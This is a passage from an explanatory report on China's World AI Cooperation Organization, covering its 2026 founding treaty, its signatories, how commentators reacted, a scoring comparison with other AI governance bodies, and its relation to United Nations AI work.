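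Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the Global Times that the United States, the European Union, Japan and others all manage technology exports. That is true and a fair defence of the draft, but it is hard to reconcile with Li's warning that restrictions turn AI into an exclusive game. If export controls are a normal way to protect national security, China can only object that particular American controls are excessive, which is a narrower complaint than Li's.

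### What a self-interested motive changes

None of this makes Li's argument false. A generic drug maker would profit from shorter patents, but it may still be right that patients pay too much. Epoch AI's estimates of who owns AI chips help show whether a few companies hold most of the world's compute, and those estimates don't depend on what China gains or does.

Motive matters more for the promise to share, because nobody can check today what China will do in 2030. In the short run, self-interest makes the promise more believable, because Chinese companies need foreign users and the government gains influence when people adopt their models. Graylin and colleagues argue similarly that sceptics are right about the motive behind Chinese offers to the United States, but should ask whether an arrangement improves on the status quo.

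The incentives could change, however. Schaefer says Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models because rising training costs make it tempting to charge for access, and because more powerful models are riskier to release. Alibaba has already kept some models more closed, which laboratory leaders described as a business decision. A Chinese company that took the lead would have even more to lose by giving its model away. The government could also make the automatic licence for open-source releases discretionary, since it would already have a filing system in place.

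How far to trust the promise therefore depends on what China could take back. It could cut off an online service or stop approving new releases, but it couldn't take back a model that a university in Nairobi has already downloaded or the training of an engineer who has gone home. A government that wants to use Chinese AI can protect itself by keeping its own copies of open models and making sure its hospitals could switch to another supplier.

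## How did others respond, and what became of the proposed organization?

Journalists in 2025 mostly read Li's speech as a Chinese bid to compete with the United States over the rules for AI. A year later 29 countries signed a treaty to found WAICO, and by November 2026 the Chinese government counted 38. Nearly all are developing countries, and the 37 whose names are public include no member of the European Union or of the G7, a group of rich democracies. WAICO was still largely not operating, though China had ratified the treaty and was working to get the organization running.

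### Reactions in 2025

Most early coverage was about rivalry. *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, an explainer in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, described the new body as an attempt to challenge US influence over AI rules. CNN's headline contrasted the proposal with a United States that "goes it alone". According to Outlook Business, Trump had vowed the week before to "do whatever it takes" to keep America's lead, which included countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

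Some reactions were friendlier. Eric Olander of the China-Global South Project said that China was offering products suited to lower-income countries, which often lack the data centres for more demanding systems. At the same conference, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, supported an international consortium on emerging AI risks. But a consortium on those risks could do much of its work with only the few countries that build frontier models, whereas Li wanted everyone included.

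In 2025, *Nature* published an editorial titled "China is leading the world on AI governance: other countries must engage". Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, also cite it among the sceptical commentary, for its questions about who would pay for WAICO, who would decide, and how an organization open to everyone could make effective rules. These doubts are compatible with the title's call to engage, since governments that want a say in how WAICO works have a reason to get involved early.

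The US government's position was much the same a year later. At a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, US representatives argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Chinese representatives presented their country's cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality. These arguments address separate issues, since how heavily a country regulates AI doesn't determine how widely the country shares it.

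### From proposal to treaty

In July 2025 WAICO had a name and a proposed home in Shanghai, but no members or published charter. According to Outlook Business, Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join. Xi took up the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. By mid-June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

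No country had formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists some of the people who signed, including Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, a deputy head of Russia's presidential office, and deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan.

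Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, within two weeks of the first signing. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats in Beijing signed for the other six, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows. In November the Chinese foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, one more than at the end of July, without naming the newest member.

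### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, published the names of the first 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which counts Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
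| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC also repeats a Chinese estimate that these countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share looks too high, since they have roughly 3.3 billion people, closer to 40% of the world total. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of those people.

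China did best in its own region, where seven of the eleven members of ASEAN signed. According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" there by offering help with AI skills. Thailand's leader attended the Shanghai conference, but Thailand is not on the list of signatories. India is not on it either, although it belongs to the BRICS group of emerging economies with Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa.

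India has instead joined Pax Silica, a framework for cooperation on AI supply chains that the United States launched in late 2025 and leads. Its signatories also include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines and Israel, according to Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*. They quote George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. The timing only partly supports his view, because Li proposed WAICO months before Pax Silica existed. But none of these six countries is among WAICO's 37 named signatories, so the two groups do seem to draw on different parts of the world.

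The absences limit what WAICO can do about the restrictions Li complained of. The United States is not a member, and neither are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands, home to the other leading makers of advanced chips or of the machines that print them.

### The founding agreement

The treaty makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Members commit to following the purposes of the UN Charter.

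According to SESEC, the organization is supposed to have a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can create working groups and subsidiary bodies. Any state may join, and the Council can admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organizations as observers.

WAICO has three priorities. It will help developing countries build AI skills through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will also match countries that need AI with suppliers and encourage members to develop open-source projects together. Finally, it will support the UN's work on AI and development.

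These priorities are more modest than the plan Ma described in 2025. He put guidelines first, and the treaty still mentions global governance, but the practical work is now mostly training and matchmaking. China is the only member with a large range of competitive AI products to sell, so matchmaking suits it well, and most matches will probably be between Chinese companies and foreign customers. That could still help a hospital in Kenya, a founding member, if the hospital needs a cheap system and doesn't know whom to ask.

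SESEC's summary doesn't cover how the Council votes, who pays, or how many countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. One vote per country would give Lesotho the same say as China, while a consensus rule would let any member block a decision. Funding could matter even more than the voting rule, because if China pays for most of the Secretariat and the training, other members may hesitate to outvote it.

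### What WAICO has done so far

After signing a treaty, a government normally has to ratify it, often through its legislature, before it binds the country. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China was leading the way in ratifying it. No other ratification appears to have been reported by early December. That doesn't yet suggest that members have lost interest, because less than five months had passed since the signing, which isn't long for a treaty.

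Guo said that WAICO was still in preparation and that China would work to get it operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. After the eight later countries had signed, SESEC reported that the organization had not yet settled its leadership. The most specific benefit offered to members so far is the Chinese commerce ministry's promise of extra help with technology exports. That promise comes from one government, and the export rules it would soften were still a draft.

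### How WAICO compares with other AI bodies

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to work out in June 2026 where WAICO would fit among existing arrangements. They chose fifteen, including treaties, declarations, regional strategies and organizations, and scored each from public documents. For what they call orientation, they rated how strongly a document emphasises each of several principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1, and then calculated:

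orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means a document leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative score means it leans towards rights and safety. Breadth runs from 0 for a body with closed membership to 1 for one that any state can join. Formal structure counts how many of five features a body has: a budget, a secretariat, a published charter, voting rules and a clear list of members.

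| Instrument or body | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| GPAI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

The most obvious comparison to WAICO is the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which a group of mostly rich countries founded in 2020. GPAI's members commit to human rights and democratic values, but WAICO does not require this commitment. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organization combines WAICO's open membership with its emphasis on sovereignty and development. Only China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 has a similar position, and it is a declaration with no staff or members.

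They also found that none of the eight Western and like-minded arrangements makes development a central goal, while six of the other seven do. Whatever Li's motives, this supports part of his case, because the best-organized AI bodies have given little attention to how widely countries share in the technology.

The orientation formula is unbalanced, though. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so scores can range from −2 to +3. A document that fully emphasised all five would score 3 − 2 = +1 and wrongly appear to favour sovereignty and development. UNESCO's +1.0 could reflect such equal emphasis. That cannot explain WAICO's +2.0, but the gap between its score and those of the UN bodies is less reliable than the decimal suggests.

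Breadth has a different problem, because it measures who may join rather than who does. WAICO gets the maximum for admitting any state, but its 37 named signatories are about 19% of the 197 states that SESEC counts. Its membership would be only somewhat larger than that of the more selective GPAI, which had 28 member countries, plus the European Union, after its 2022 summit.

The scores also rate WAICO as it was proposed, before the treaty gave it a charter, a Secretariat and a list of members. Those additions would raise its score for formal structure to at least 3 on paper. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they compared China's early statement of intent with finished legal texts, which tend to be more specific. They have published their data so that others can check it, but have not yet tested whether independent coders would give the same scores.

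Another objection is that they left out the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with nearly every country as a member, which has long worked on the digital divide. Guey and colleagues reply that the ITU is a technical agency, whereas WAICO would be a general organization for governing AI. That answer was fair in June but is weaker now, because an organization that mainly trains people and arranges technical cooperation looks much more like the ITU.

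### Did the predictions come true?

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. They also expected it to set no political or values-based condition for entry and to have little overlap with GPAI.

The membership list supports the first claim. Most signatories are poor or middle-income countries, though a few, such as Brunei and Oman, are fairly rich. The second claim is also correct, at least under the published terms. Democracies such as Brazil and South Africa have joined alongside one-party states such as Cuba and Laos.

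Only Brazil, Serbia and Senegal belong to both WAICO and GPAI, although GPAI has reportedly invited Malaysia. None of GPAI's fifteen founding members has signed up to WAICO.

These predictions were not very risky. Reports of which regions the invited countries came from were already circulating in June, and Guey and colleagues say they based their expectations on that information. China had also promised from the start that the organization would be open. The results show that the organization developed as planned, but they are only modest evidence for the broader theory that AI governance is splitting into two poles.

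The countries in both camps are some evidence against that theory. Brazil, Serbia and Senegal evidently see no contradiction between GPAI's democratic commitments and WAICO's emphasis on sovereignty. Kenya was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the study classes as a US-led body with a values test. It may be sensible for a government with few AI resources of its own to join both camps.

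### Supporters and doubters

WAICO's most prominent supporter is António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. He also said that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", which is very close to Li's warning.

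Guterres's words support Li's diagnosis more than his remedy. The phrase "natural development" describes WAICO's origins and is fairly mild praise. He also said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and the UN comes much closer to providing that than an organization with 38 members. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, was warmer, telling the conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. His support was to be expected, since Kazakhstan is a founding member and borders China.

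Xinhua called WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organization to deal with AI, but whether it is depends on the definition. GPAI is an intergovernmental body and six years older. Unlike WAICO, it has no treaty of its own. Its founders created it with a joint statement, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, hosts it.

Kendra Schaefer, whose comments on dependence on Chinese technology appeared in the DigiChina collection, considers WAICO a deliberate counterweight to GPAI. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found organizations for governing technology have not been particularly successful. She thinks this offer is more attractive than most because many developing countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in writing. Even so, she said she wouldn't be convinced until a broader range of countries signed.

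Schaefer was writing shortly after the first 29 countries had signed, and the eight that have signed since do little to meet her condition. They include Vietnam, a sizeable economy, and Georgia, the third European country to sign, but no major AI power or rich democracy.

In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, an August article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, Thome (2026) wrote that little was known about WAICO or how it would fit into China's wider plans. She suggested watching whether it gains more members. Membership growth would be some evidence of China's appeal, but a government can sign a treaty to maintain good relations and then do nothing. Ratifications and budget contributions would be better evidence of commitment because they require some effort or money.

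### Partner or rival of the United Nations?

The UN was already working on part of Li's agenda through its own new AI bodies, with European support. On 26 August 2025, a month after Li's speech, the General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss policy. Huanqiu reported that the panel is to present annual reports to the Dialogue, which meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, called for fair access to AI and for developing countries to take a full part in shaping the rules. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the new bodies would help countries, above all developing ones, build up their AI skills.

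Chinese officials present WAICO as a complement to this work. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Both are accurate in a sense. The treaty commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and supporting the UN is one of its priorities, but it is not a UN agency and doesn't answer to the General Assembly.

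Guey and colleagues consider three roles for WAICO: a competitor to Western-led clubs, a complement to the UN, and a place where developing countries coordinate. They think the last fits best and call it "a caucus with an address". On this view, members would agree on a position in Shanghai and then argue for it at the UN. Basu expects much the same. Such coordination is ordinary diplomacy, and EU countries do it all the time. Coordinating through WAICO would strengthen the UN as the place where governments settle the rules, but also China's position within it.

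For now, there is little direct competition between WAICO and the UN bodies. The UN panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue gives governments a place to talk, while WAICO plans to train people and arrange projects. The UN bodies do not supply computing power or models, so a country that wants practical help could reasonably use WAICO as well.

That could change if WAICO returns to Ma's original plan and drafts its own technical and ethical guidelines. Members might then adopt standards written in Shanghai before the UN had agreed on any. SESEC asks whether the organization's openness will lead to genuine pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. The answer may depend on the Council's voting rules and on whether members other than China will pay for the staff who draft the standards.
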